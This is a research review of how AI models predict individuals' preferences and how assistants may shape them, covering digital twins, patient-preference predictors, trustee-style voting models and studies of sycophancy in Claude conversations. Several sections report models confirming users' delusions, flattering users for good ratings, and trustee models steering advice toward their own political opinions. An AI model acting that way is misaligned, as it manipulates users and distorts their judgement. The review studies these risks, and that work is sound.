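AI researchers have tried to predict individuals by building "digital twins", language models that answer new questions as a particular person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing inference from a long conversation. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, about their lives and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys and played games for money, and repeated both two weeks later. A model then received each person's interview, survey answers or both, and predicted the answers the researchers had held back. The revised version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

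Its main test was the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes. The model predicted 60.4 percent of answers correctly from only demographic facts such as age and party, which is hardly better than guessing the most common answer for everybody. It predicted 69.4 percent from the interview, and 72.8 percent from the interview and survey together. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5 percent of the time.

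How consistently people repeat their own answers is a sensible benchmark, since a model can't reasonably be expected to predict answers that people don't repeat. Some of the changes are presumably carelessness, and some may come from people who never had a settled view. But researchers often divide the model's score by this consistency, which makes weak predictions look strong. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the earlier version of the study scored 0.86 on this scale, while demographics alone scored 0.74, so most of the score required no knowledge of the individual beyond demographics.

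A more informative measure compares the model with both an impersonal guess and the person's own consistency. On the social survey, those two are 20.2 percentage points apart. The model closes half of that gap with the interview, and two thirds with the interview and survey together.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built digital twins of 2,058 Americans, who had each spent nearly two and a half hours answering some 500 questions. It held back their answers to classic experiments on biases and to questions about whether they would buy 40 products at given prices.

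| Task | Impersonal guess | Simulation | Same people, asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social survey (Park and colleagues) | 59.3% (most common answer) | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Games for money, average error (Park and colleagues) | 0.28 (average choice) | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Bias experiments and purchases (Toubia and colleagues) | 59.2% (random answer) | 71.7% | 81.7% |

The middle row matters most for an assistant because it covers choices with real money at stake. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with somebody else. The simulations' errors were no lower than those from guessing that everyone would choose the average. Interviewing people for two hours improved predictions of what else they would say, but not of what they would do in these games. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal people's values but not how they act on them when incentives change.

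Longer conversations may not make a model's predictions much more accurate. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each interview, accuracy on the social survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. They think that once a model has the relevant facts, further details make little difference. But the interviews covered people's whole lives, whereas a record of three years of dinners would contain many actual choices. Nobody has tested how well a model could predict someone's dinner choices from such a record.

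### How personal the predictions are

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a larger test. The researchers invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and compared each person's answers with their twin's. A twin that is one point off on a seven-point scale scores 0.833 for accuracy.

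The twins averaged 0.748. Twins that knew only demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, so the five hundred answers added almost nothing. The twins did somewhat better at ranking people, for instance by how keen they were on an idea. On that measure, the correlation with the real answers was 0.20, against 0.15 for demographics alone. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 percent of the differences between people.

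Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng and colleagues' checks, which tests whether a simulation resembles the real person more than a generic model, and got a better result. Their simulations that used interviews and surveys matched the person 73 percent of the time and the generic model 64 percent. Their demographic simulations, however, resembled the generic model more than the person.

It's hard to say how much of this improvement comes from newer models and how much from easier questions. Opus 5.5 is much stronger than the models of early 2025, and Park and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o corrected some distortions less well. But they were mostly predicting attitudes from other attitudes, whereas a personality test may reveal little about somebody's taste in luxury goods. Similarly, years of conversations about a user's meals could give an assistant very little basis for predicting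 how she would choose a pension.

Both groups found that the simulations are more rational than the people they simulate. Toubia and colleagues asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10 percent of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5 percent of those who take it. About 45 percent of the people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of their twins. In another task, the twins always chose the best strategy, while people chose it about 30 percent of the time.

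Nobody showed the participants their twins' answers and asked whether they agreed, so we don't know whether a twin gives the answer that its original would give with more attention and better arithmetic. If it does, that could be good news for libertarian paternalism, and Toubia and colleagues ask whether twins should count as "improved" humans. But the twins also differed from their originals where no arithmetic was involved. About 45 percent of the people supported more deportations, while 74 percent of the twins opposed them. And in Park and colleagues' games, "rational" means earning as much as possible, so someone who shares her money with a stranger counts as less rational even though she hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

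An assistant can avoid some bad guesses by asking the person when it is unsure. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested a model that answered survey questions on a person's behalf only when its confidence exceeded 75 percent. It answered 51 percent of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, and left the rest to the person. This seems a good arrangement for small choices, such as where to eat. But the confidence came from the model's own probabilities, so a model that assigns a high probability to a stereotyped answer will give that answer without asking.

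It is still unclear how much asking an LLM "digital twin" of a person can replace asking the person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks mainly test twins against answers researchers already have, so they don't show how many future questions researchers could skip asking people.

### AI predictors of patients' wishes

Medicine offers the most direct comparison between AI's predictions and those of people who know the patient. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the usual proposal to the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler. In 2014 they suggested surveying a large population about hypothetical treatments, then using facts such as a patient's age, education and religion to estimate what she would want.

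*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first working patient preference predictor based on machine learning. The algorithm used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people to predict their stated wishes about treatment after a cardiac arrest. It predicted these wishes at least as well as the participants' relatives did, according to *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, a news item from the Technical University of Munich.

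The algorithm did well compared with relatives, but the stroke cases showed that someone can predict well knowing only what most people want. An algorithm that has learned from other patients' answers has that knowledge, and relatives usually don't. A relative who had the same statistics might do better than either the algorithm or a relative without them.

A more ambitious proposal is to train a language model on everything a patient has written. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that if the patient's messages contain clear evidence of her wishes, the family and doctors can read them directly, in context. Without such evidence, the paper argues, the model will still produce a plausible answer, based at best on what similar people want.

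The second half of the dilemma is persuasive, and Peng and colleagues' results support it. The first half leaves out evidence that is useful but not explicit. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained an explicit answer to about one survey question in ten, but some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions that she studies full time probably doesn't have a boss, even if she never says so. A patient's wishes may be harder to infer. Still, a model that could find three relevant remarks in twenty years of messages would save the patient's family a lot of reading, and they could then judge the remarks themselves.

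### Asking a model to serve long-term interests

All these systems try to reproduce what a person would say or do. A choice engine like the one Sunstein has in mind would sometimes advise her according to her interests instead. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model switches to advising people this way.

In political theory, a delegate votes as her constituents would, while a trustee votes for what she thinks is best for them. Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 100 varied American voters with biographies. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on policies on each voter's behalf. Some policies were contested, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and others had strong expert support, such as vaccination and limits on carbon emissions.

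As a delegate, the model simply predicted the voter's choice. As a trustee, it estimated how good each result would be for that voter, from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the estimates for each option:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The trustee voted for whichever option had the higher total. When α is 1, all thirty years count equally, and when it is small, the first five years matter most. Suppose a model gives "yes" 40 points in the first period and 70 in every later one, and "no" 60 points at first and 50 afterwards. With α at 1, "yes" wins by 390 to 310. With α at 0.2, "no" wins by about 72 to 57. (The researchers also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.)

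The voters were invented, so nobody could ask them how much the future mattered to them. The researchers chose that value, α, and the model generated the scores.

Each model also gave its own opinion on every policy, with no voter in mind. On contested policies, these default opinions leaned liberal. When the models switched from delegate to long-term trustee, their votes' agreement with the defaults rose from 57 to 72 percent for Claude Sonnet and from 63 to 83 percent for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent.

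The shift was very uneven. The percentages here are the share of votes on contested policies that matched the model's own opinion, averaged over the four models.

| Simulated voters | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Earning under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Earning over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

If a Republican's delegate voted with the model about 20% of the time, their trustee would do so 60% of the time. The trustees favoured the views of people who already agreed with the model.

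A trustee's vote can match the model's own opinion without being biased. A voter on a low income might oppose public healthcare and a state pension but gain from both, and a trustee is supposed to notice this. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet's votes as trustee even moved slightly away from the model's own opinion. But on compulsory sex education, the trustees of three models voted the model's way for practically all 100 people, and self-interest doesn't easily explain that. Some of those people presumably had no children at school, and some had religious objections. The models' estimates of what was good for a voter probably also reflected the models' own views about what is good for society.

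On policies with expert support, the trustees' votes generally moved toward the experts' position. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 to nearly 100 percent. Fulay and colleagues see this as a possible benefit to weigh against the trustees' bias. But the model's own opinion matched the experts' on all of these policies, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees' votes reflected the evidence or, again, the model's own opinion.

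These models are old now. The two larger ones showed bigger shifts on contested policies than the smaller model from the same company, but four models are too few to establish a trend. Opus 5.5 had almost no partisan lean in Park and colleagues' simulations, but this doesn't show that the problem has gone away, because the simulations tested it as a delegate. A model can predict a conservative's answers without any lean and still give her liberal advice when someone asks it what would be good for her.

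The human choice architects in Cologne similarly imposed their own patience on other people. They differed among themselves, so a Chooser might have had an architect whose patience matched his own. But if one model advises millions of people, they all get the same architect. Fulay and colleagues warn that trustee-like systems could concentrate power in the companies that build them.

### Fair comparisons

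Park and colleagues' 72.8 percent doesn't show that AI predicts people's answers better than the relatives who scored 68 percent, because a random guess gets 35 percent of the social survey right but half of a set of yes-or-no questions about treatment. The people and topics were also different. The Swiss study is the fairest comparison, because the algorithm and the relatives predicted the same people's wishes. Comparing a twin's answers with the repeated answers of the person it models is also fair, though someone who gives the same answer twice may not have thought about it either time.

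None of these studies directly measures what people would endorse on reflection, and accurately predicting their choices or answers can't establish it. Grossmann's experiment measured what people choose when they know the odds, but knowing the odds doesn't guarantee that they reflected. Fulay and colleagues call for future work on whether real people endorse trustee-style reasoning once they understand the trade-offs.

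*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, because it let people respond to an AI system that spoke for them. In four workshops, 15 participants trained an agent to represent their wishes about future medical care. The study reports 86.7 percent agreement with the agent, which surprised the researchers. Relatives usually score lower, but they have to predict answers they haven't seen, while these participants were responding to an agent they had just trained. Some participants may have agreed because the agent represented their wishes accurately, and others because it put into words something they hadn't yet decided.

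## How a conversation changes the preferences it is meant to discover

When a relative wrongly guesses what a patient wants, the patient's own answer reveals the mistake, but an assistant that guesses wrongly may persuade its user to agree, and she will then sincerely say it was right. This may have happened to some of the people who trained an agent to speak for them about medical care. Such persuasion would make the "as judged by themselves" standard rather easy to meet, because the assistant would have helped to form the judgement it has to satisfy.

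### From a guess to a preference

An assistant can change a person's preference by asking about it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of psychology suggesting that people often form a preference when someone asks for it, instead of recalling one they already had. After people choose between two things, they often value the chosen one more than before and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Suppose an assistant asks the dieter whether health matters more to her than comfort, and she says yes without much thought. Saying so may strengthen her preference for health, making her answer more accurate afterwards than when she gave it.

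The order of the options matters too. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) describes experiments by the psychologists Dana Carney and Mahzarin Banaji in which people preferred to buy from the first salesperson they met and tended to choose the first of two products they saw in quick succession. Pettigrew notes that this happens when people have no strong preference beforehand. So if an assistant lists noodle soup before pizza, an undecided user may choose the soup because it came first, though a user who firmly wants pizza probably won't change her mind.

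An assistant can also influence a user by agreeing with her. Researchers call a language model sycophantic when it flatters people or confirms what they already think. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which people who discussed real conflicts with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. A user who half wants to apologise may no longer want to after asking such an assistant whether she was in the right.

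An assistant with memory can then carry an early guess into later advice. Suppose the dieter has no preference between noodles and pizza, and takes whichever is listed first 70 percent of the time. She mentions her diet once, so the assistant lists noodles first. After ten orders, it has a record of about seven noodle dishes and three pizzas. This looks like a preference for noodles, so the assistant has more reason to keep listing them first. If she had mentioned a craving for cheese instead, the assistant would have listed pizza first and recorded about seven pizzas.

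Someone who chose noodles 70 percent of the time wherever they appeared would leave the same record. The assistant could tell the two users apart by occasionally changing the order, but it would first have to suspect that its list was influencing the choices. After a year of noodles, she may also have come to like them better, making the guess correct.

Other experiments suggest that people do act on what these systems tell them. In a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Sharma and colleagues, people willingly took an AI system's advice about their lives, with no lasting gain in well-being. In an older experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, writing with a language model that favoured one opinion shifted the opinions in the finished texts. Neither result shows that a lasting preference changed, since people can follow advice or accept a suggested sentence without being convinced.

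### What happens in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for such effects in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. More than 95 percent of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's, though that is a loose test on a four-level scale.

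Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. By values they mean lasting principles, so a passing wish for pizza doesn't count. The definition resembles Thaler and Sunstein's standard and has the same difficulty, because a transcript rarely reveals a person's own values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. Anthropic gives the approximate rates in its summary of the study.

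| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe | A severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life |

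The rates are low partly because people often use Claude for programming, where there is little to distort. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. Some users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them, and Claude called the partner "toxic" or told them to leave. For others, Claude wrote complete messages to send to someone they were dating, including the emojis, and said how many hours to wait before replying.

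Users asked for verdicts and scripts, and Claude provided them, so hardly any of this looks like a choice architect quietly steering people. A libertarian might say that users were exercising their freedom by handing the decision over, and Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself. In their example of a patient who defers to a doctor, the outcome depends on whether the doctor does what the patient considers to be in her interest. But a user who asks what she ought to value hasn't given the assistant a goal, so it can't limit itself to choosing the means.

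They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. About 1 conversation in 2,000 contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and about 1 in 5,500 contained signs that a user had acted against her own values. Some people had sent a message Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A few of them may have regretted the result, since a message that gets a warm reply is less likely to feel inauthentic.

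In this sample, Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably changed. This offers limited reassurance, because their method detects a change only if the user recognises it and mentions it in the same conversation. It would miss a user who had absorbed the assistant's values so thoroughly that they saw nothing to object to.

### Why approval is a poor guide

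Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation, for all three kinds of disempowerment.

The pattern changed when users seemed to have acted on the advice. Approval fell below average if there were signs that they had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average and, unlike the first group, had apparently found nothing to regret.

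This doesn't prove that people like being disempowered. Nobody showed the same users a different reply, and users who rate conversations may be unusual. A lonely person might give a thumbs up because she had a chance to talk for two hours, whatever the assistant said about her sister. The ratings do show that approval isn't enough to establish that an assistant's advice is good, because approval was high both among users who later regretted what they did and among users who never noticed anything wrong.

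Ratings matter beyond the individual conversation because developers have used them to train assistants. They often train a "preference model" to predict which replies people will prefer, then train the assistant to produce replies that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 invented conversations designed to draw disempowering replies from an assistant. They generated 32 replies for each conversation. Selecting the ones the preference model scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or much less common.

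So the training signal didn't strongly encourage such behavior, but it did little to discourage it. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Even so, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because the models had changed, users had begun to confide more, or different people were leaving ratings.

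### Before, during or after

If thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are unreliable, developers might try to serve what users really prefer, but they would still have to decide which point in time to take those preferences from. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food.

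This is the dieter's problem again, but Alice's assistant can also change what she wants. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her before the assistant changed her preferences.

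The usual mathematical model of an AI system's decisions has a single reward function, whose scores stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues make the scores depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions:

R_θ(s, a, s′)

A person's score for an action is how good she would consider it, in state of mind θ, for action *a* to take the world from situation *s* to situation *s′*. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, so she may rate the same action terrible in her current state of mind and excellent in the one she is about to have.

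Their simplest example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him one anyway, he scores it at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them is ahead by the third conspiracy theory. If it used only his initial preferences, it would never show him the first.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count, and find a serious weakness in each.

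| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | She may legitimately change her mind, and the system will ignore it |
| Those she has at each moment | It can pay to turn her into someone easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so any method of persuasion may pay |
| Those she has now, with the future left out | Some influence pays off immediately, as clickbait does |
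| Those she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on them |
| Those she has at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | There may be very little the system can do |
| Those that somebody has picked out as correct | Somebody has to pick them |
| All those she could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only thing that qualifies |

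Training on people's ratings comes closest to using the preferences they have at the end of a conversation, because they judge a reply after reading it. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain sycophancy, since a model can earn a good rating by flattering the rater or sounding authoritative.

Sticking to the initial preferences doesn't always protect the person either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his initial preferences would urge him to become a poet and keep him in that life.

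Thaler and Sunstein's idealised chooser belongs in the seventh row of the table. An assistant that corrects for a user's biases treats one set of preferences as the right one, and McCord complained that the system's definition of a bias determines which set.

All of this assumes that the system already knows every preference the person could have and how each action would change those preferences, so more data about Alice wouldn't settle which row to choose. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can fit a case where the influence seems welcome. Suppose Bob hates opera instead of conspiracy theories, but after sitting through one opera, he loves every opera he hears. His scores could be the same, but most people would say that somebody had done him a favour.

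### Judging from the end

Kanwal and Tran want an assistant's influence to pass a test of reflective endorsement, which they define from the later standpoint. They take everything that happened over some period, call it τ, and ask how dissatisfied the person is with it given the preferences she has at the end, θ_T. The assistant passes if that dissatisfaction stays below a limit:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Relying on later judgements fits how people often talk about good advice. Thaler's dinner guests thanked him after he removed the cashews, and a user may later be grateful that her assistant asked whether she really wanted to send an angry email. Later judgements can also draw on what a person has learned since.

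But Bob the conspiracy theorist would easily pass this test, because he looks back with complete satisfaction, using judgement that the system gave him. Any test that relies only on the user's later judgement rewards an assistant for leaving users satisfied, even if it did so by changing what satisfies them.

Kanwal and Tran don't discuss this weakness when they define the test, but two of their other requirements help with it. The first is that an assistant shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. This would rule out what happened to Bob, assuming the conspiracy theories are false. It wouldn't rule out an assistant gradually leading the dieter to care more about being thin and less about enjoying her food, because her preferences could change this way without her believing anything false.

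Their other requirement limits how much an assistant may change someone. At each time t, they measure the distance Δ(t) between the preferences she is likely to have with the assistant and those she would have had under some comparison. They then limit both the total and the speed:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and every Δ(t) ≤ δ

The comparison might be with an assistant that barely intervenes or, in education, with a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran don't say how large the limits should be, and it's hard to see how anyone would set them, since no one can observe the dieter's life with a different assistant. The limits also apply to the size of a change, not how it came about. A doctor who tells her she has diabetes may change what she wants for dinner more in one minute than an assistant could by flattering her for a year.

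### Choices that change the chooser

Some decisions change people's values no matter who advises them. Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2019 that such decisions, which lead to "transformative experiences", pose a problem for the "as judged by themselves" standard. Pettigrew gives the example of a man who is deciding whether to adopt a child. He slightly prefers to stay child-free, but he knows that if he adopted, he would love the child and be very glad he had adopted. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would approve afterwards, so the nudge would meet the standard. Yet it would have led him to do something he didn't want to do and changed his values so that he liked the result.

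A natural repair is to ask him both before and after. Pettigrew shows that this fails too, with a second person who wants to be a parent and would still prefer being one afterwards, but would value his whole life far less. He puts illustrative numbers on how much each person values the two lives:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
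| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Before becoming a parent, the unhappy parent values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. Afterwards he values them at 12 and 8, so he still prefers parenthood. Yet if he had stayed child-free, he would have gone on valuing his life at 120, with only a slight regret.

Pettigrew proposes that people should decide on behalf of all their selves, past, present and future, giving each some weight. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 to the unhappy parent. Not adopting is worth 120, so nobody should nudge him into adopting. For the happy parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, and not adopting is worth 12.

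The happy parent's case is awkward for Pettigrew because he introduced it as one in which the nudge seems plainly wrong, yet his own test allows it. With these numbers, the test would forbid the nudge only if the man gave his present self more than about 97 percent of the weight. He is free to do that, but Pettigrew acknowledges that many people have never settled on any weights. If an assistant asked such people about their weights, it would be helping to form those as well as their preferences.

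In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the standard is indeterminate for life-changing decisions because people might be happy either way. They suggest that looking directly at welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. Sunstein had said much the same about Mary's health plan, which is easier to change than a family, and about Thomas's operation.

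Advice about dinner rarely changes what a person values, but advice about whether to leave a partner can. Suppose a user leaves her partner on an assistant's advice, comes to value her independence, and thanks the assistant. If it had advised patience, she might have come to value the marriage and thanked it for that. She would be sincere in both cases, so the assistant's developers could not tell from her thanks which advice was better.

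### Friends, teachers and books

Friends, teachers and books also change what people want, and most people are glad of it. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and that Aristotle thought moral education should shape desires. A person who never spoke to an assistant would still pick up preferences from her parents and advertisements. So an assistant's influence can't be objectionable merely because it exists or because it is large, since a good teacher may change a student far more than a flatterer does.

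Checking whether what people are told is true seems a more promising test. Kanwal and Tran found in earlier research that students' preferences about their education rested partly on mistaken popular theories, and changed when someone corrected the mistakes. Few people would object to such corrections. But true statements can also steer people, as when Thomas's doctor stresses one set of real risks and leaves out the other.

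It may help to ask the person about the influence as well as the result. Pettigrew notes that someone can be glad of a choice but not of having been nudged into it, and he thinks the standard should apply to the nudge. The dieter might enjoy her noodles and still be annoyed to learn that the assistant had listed them first for a year because of one remark about her diet. A student who learns that his teacher chose the reading list to make him love poetry is less likely to mind, especially if he took the class hoping to come to love it. An assistant can easily test this by telling the dieter why the noodles are first and offering to change the order.

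That works for dinner, but Bob might be delighted to hear how he became a believer. People in his position usually need someone who disagrees with them. Most people have several friends, who give conflicting advice and have met the partner or sister being discussed. An assistant hears one side in private, and the company behind it may profit if the user comes back. Friends can also flatter, and some have financial motives of their own.

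The danger is therefore greatest for people who have nobody else to ask. Among the conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe reliance on Claude, about a quarter involved users whose other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. In most of the rest, users had some human support, though with gaps. An assistant that has agreed with a user about her quarrel for fifty messages cannot easily start disagreeing, but it can still suggest that she talk to somebody who was there.

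## How to test whether an assistant meets the standard

A user's thanks are poor evidence that an assistant met the standard when the assistant helped to form her judgement. Ordinary nudges raise the same difficulty, because people get used to whatever menu or pension plan they end up with. Most evaluations of nudges avoid the difficulty by measuring behaviour, such as how much more people save, without finding out whether they wanted to change. A few economists have asked people how much money the nudge itself is worth to them.

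### What people would pay for a nudge

Many utilities send households a Home Energy Report, a one-page letter that compares their energy use with their neighbours' and suggests ways to save. Allcott and Kessler (2016), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, worked with a gas company in New York State that sent these letters to about 10,000 households over one winter. Afterwards the households made a series of choices about the next winter, such as whether to take a $10 cheque or a $9 cheque with four more letters. Anyone who chose the $9 cheque and the letters valued the letters at $1 or more. Other choices let people give up money to stop the letters. Households already knew what the letters were like, and they had a reason to answer honestly because the company acted on their answers.

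The average household would pay about $2.80 for another year of the letters, according to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary of the later results. One in five would pay at least $9, but 34 percent preferred not to get the letters even for free. When the survey reminded people that the letters compared them with their neighbours, the average amount they would pay fell by $0.69.

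These prices come close to what the standard requires, because people who had received the letters were judging the nudge itself and not just their gas bills. An evaluation that counted only the gas saved would have missed the third of households that wanted the letters to stop. Allcott and Kessler also put the gain to society at $0.77 per household, and found that ignoring the money, time and discomfort involved in saving energy would overstate it almost fourfold. That figure includes the benefits of lower emissions, so it doesn't measure only how recipients judge the nudge. They also estimate that using an algorithm to choose who gets the letters would double the gain, which supports Sunstein's case for personalising nudges.

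In *Welfare effects of nudges*, Thunström (2019) used a similar price list for calorie labels. The study asked 417 Americans to imagine choosing between two pasta dishes without knowing which had 500 calories and which had 1,000. On average they would pay $0.39 to find out, but 45 percent would pay to avoid knowing. People with little self-control around food tended to feel worse when they learned the calories, and the information reduced their demand for the higher-calorie dish less than it did other people's. The label was meant to help these people, but they put a negative value on it, so by their own judgement it failed them. However, they judged it while imagining themselves at the table, and some might want the label when planning their week. The meals and the money were also imaginary, so the exact prices mean little.

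A price doesn't reveal whether a nudge corrected a mistake. For that, Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, compared people's choices with their own earlier answers. They asked 1,267 American car owners how far they drove, what they paid for petrol, and what they would pay each year to lease various cars if petrol were free. From this they worked out what each car should be worth to each person:

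value of the car = what she would pay if petrol were free − her yearly petrol bill

Suppose a woman drives 10,800 miles a year and pays $2.79 a gallon, which is about average. A car that does 23 miles to the gallon costs her $306 a year more in petrol than one that does 30. If she would pay $100 more for the 23-mpg car if petrol were free, it should be worth $206 less to her than the other car when she has to pay for petrol. If she still offers $50 more for it, she is overvaluing it by $256.

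The researchers then showed people fuel economy labels. On average the labels moved people toward the more efficient car, as intended, but the size of the effect was unrelated to the size of a person's mistake, so the labels corrected some people's errors and gave other people new ones. Big errors do disproportionate harm, because someone who is wrong by $200 is more likely to lease the wrong car than someone who is wrong by $100, and loses more if she does. The best estimate was that the labels slightly reduced total welfare.

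Researchers could test an assistant this way whenever they can calculate which choice follows from a user's answers, as they can with cars and electricity tariffs. The test doesn't suit a dieter deciding whether to eat pizza, because that choice can't be calculated from her answers.

### Choosing the same thing either way

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what choices can reveal when they depend partly on the frame. Suppose 60 percent of people choose X when the frame favours X, and 40 percent choose X when the frame favours Y. Assume that the frame never pushes anyone away from the option it favours. Then the 40 percent who choose X when the frame favours Y would choose X under either frame, and the 40 percent who choose Y when the frame favours X would choose Y under either frame. The remaining 20 percent choose whichever option the frame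 favours.

Nobody has to choose twice for this to work, as long as chance decides who sees which frame. Goldin and Reck applied the method to the company that changed its pension default, where 49.1 percent enrolled when they had to opt in and 85.9 percent when they had to opt out. On their assumptions, 49.1 percent would always enrol, 14.1 percent would never enrol, and 36.8 percent follow the default. Among people with a stable choice, the share who want the pension is

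49.1 / (49.1 + 14.1) = 77.7 percent

Without the assumption that frames push everyone the same way, the 60/40 split could come from a population with no stable choosers, in which 60 percent do what the frame favours and 40 percent do the opposite. Such contrary people are probably rare among employees filling in pension forms, but pushy advice may produce more of them.

The method also assumes that people who choose the same thing under both frames really want it, so it can't detect a bias that affects a person equally under every frame. For example, an employee who stays out of the pension under both frames purely because of present bias would count as someone who doesn't want one.

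The test also can't establish what the people who follow the frame want. Goldin and Reck estimate that 71 percent of them would prefer the pension, assuming they resemble stable choosers of the same age, sex, race and pay, but a different model gives 56 percent. Infante and colleagues would say that some of these people have no preference to estimate. Goldin and Reck allow for that view, which would limit the analysis to the stable choosers.

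Asking the frame-followers whether they are satisfied doesn't help, because, like Mary with her health plan, they may be just as happy with X as they would have been with Y.

### A test for an assistant

Researchers could adapt this method to test whether an assistant knows what its users would endorse. They could study people who, like Sunstein's Mary, must choose between a cheap Bronze health plan and a more generous Gold one, and who can switch later at no cost.

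1. Before any advice, each user writes down which plan she leans toward, how sure she is, and what would make her regret her choice. A random half skip this step, because stating a preference can strengthen it.
2. The assistant, which has access to her past conversations, records a guess about which plan she would endorse.
3. A coin toss decides whether the assistant frames its advice in favour of that plan or the other one. Everything it tells her must be true, and only the order and emphasis change.
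4. Three months later, she makes the choice again with the frame reversed.
5. Some users, chosen at random, get a plain table of facts instead, with the plans in random order. Others talk to a human adviser for an hour, and the adviser also records a guess and follows a coin toss.

The table gives invented results for two assistants. For simplicity, no users in this example reliably do the opposite of what the advice favours, though researchers who see both choices could count any who did.

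| What users choose under the two frames | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| The plan the assistant guessed, both times | 55% | 30% |
| The other plan, both times | 10% | 30% |
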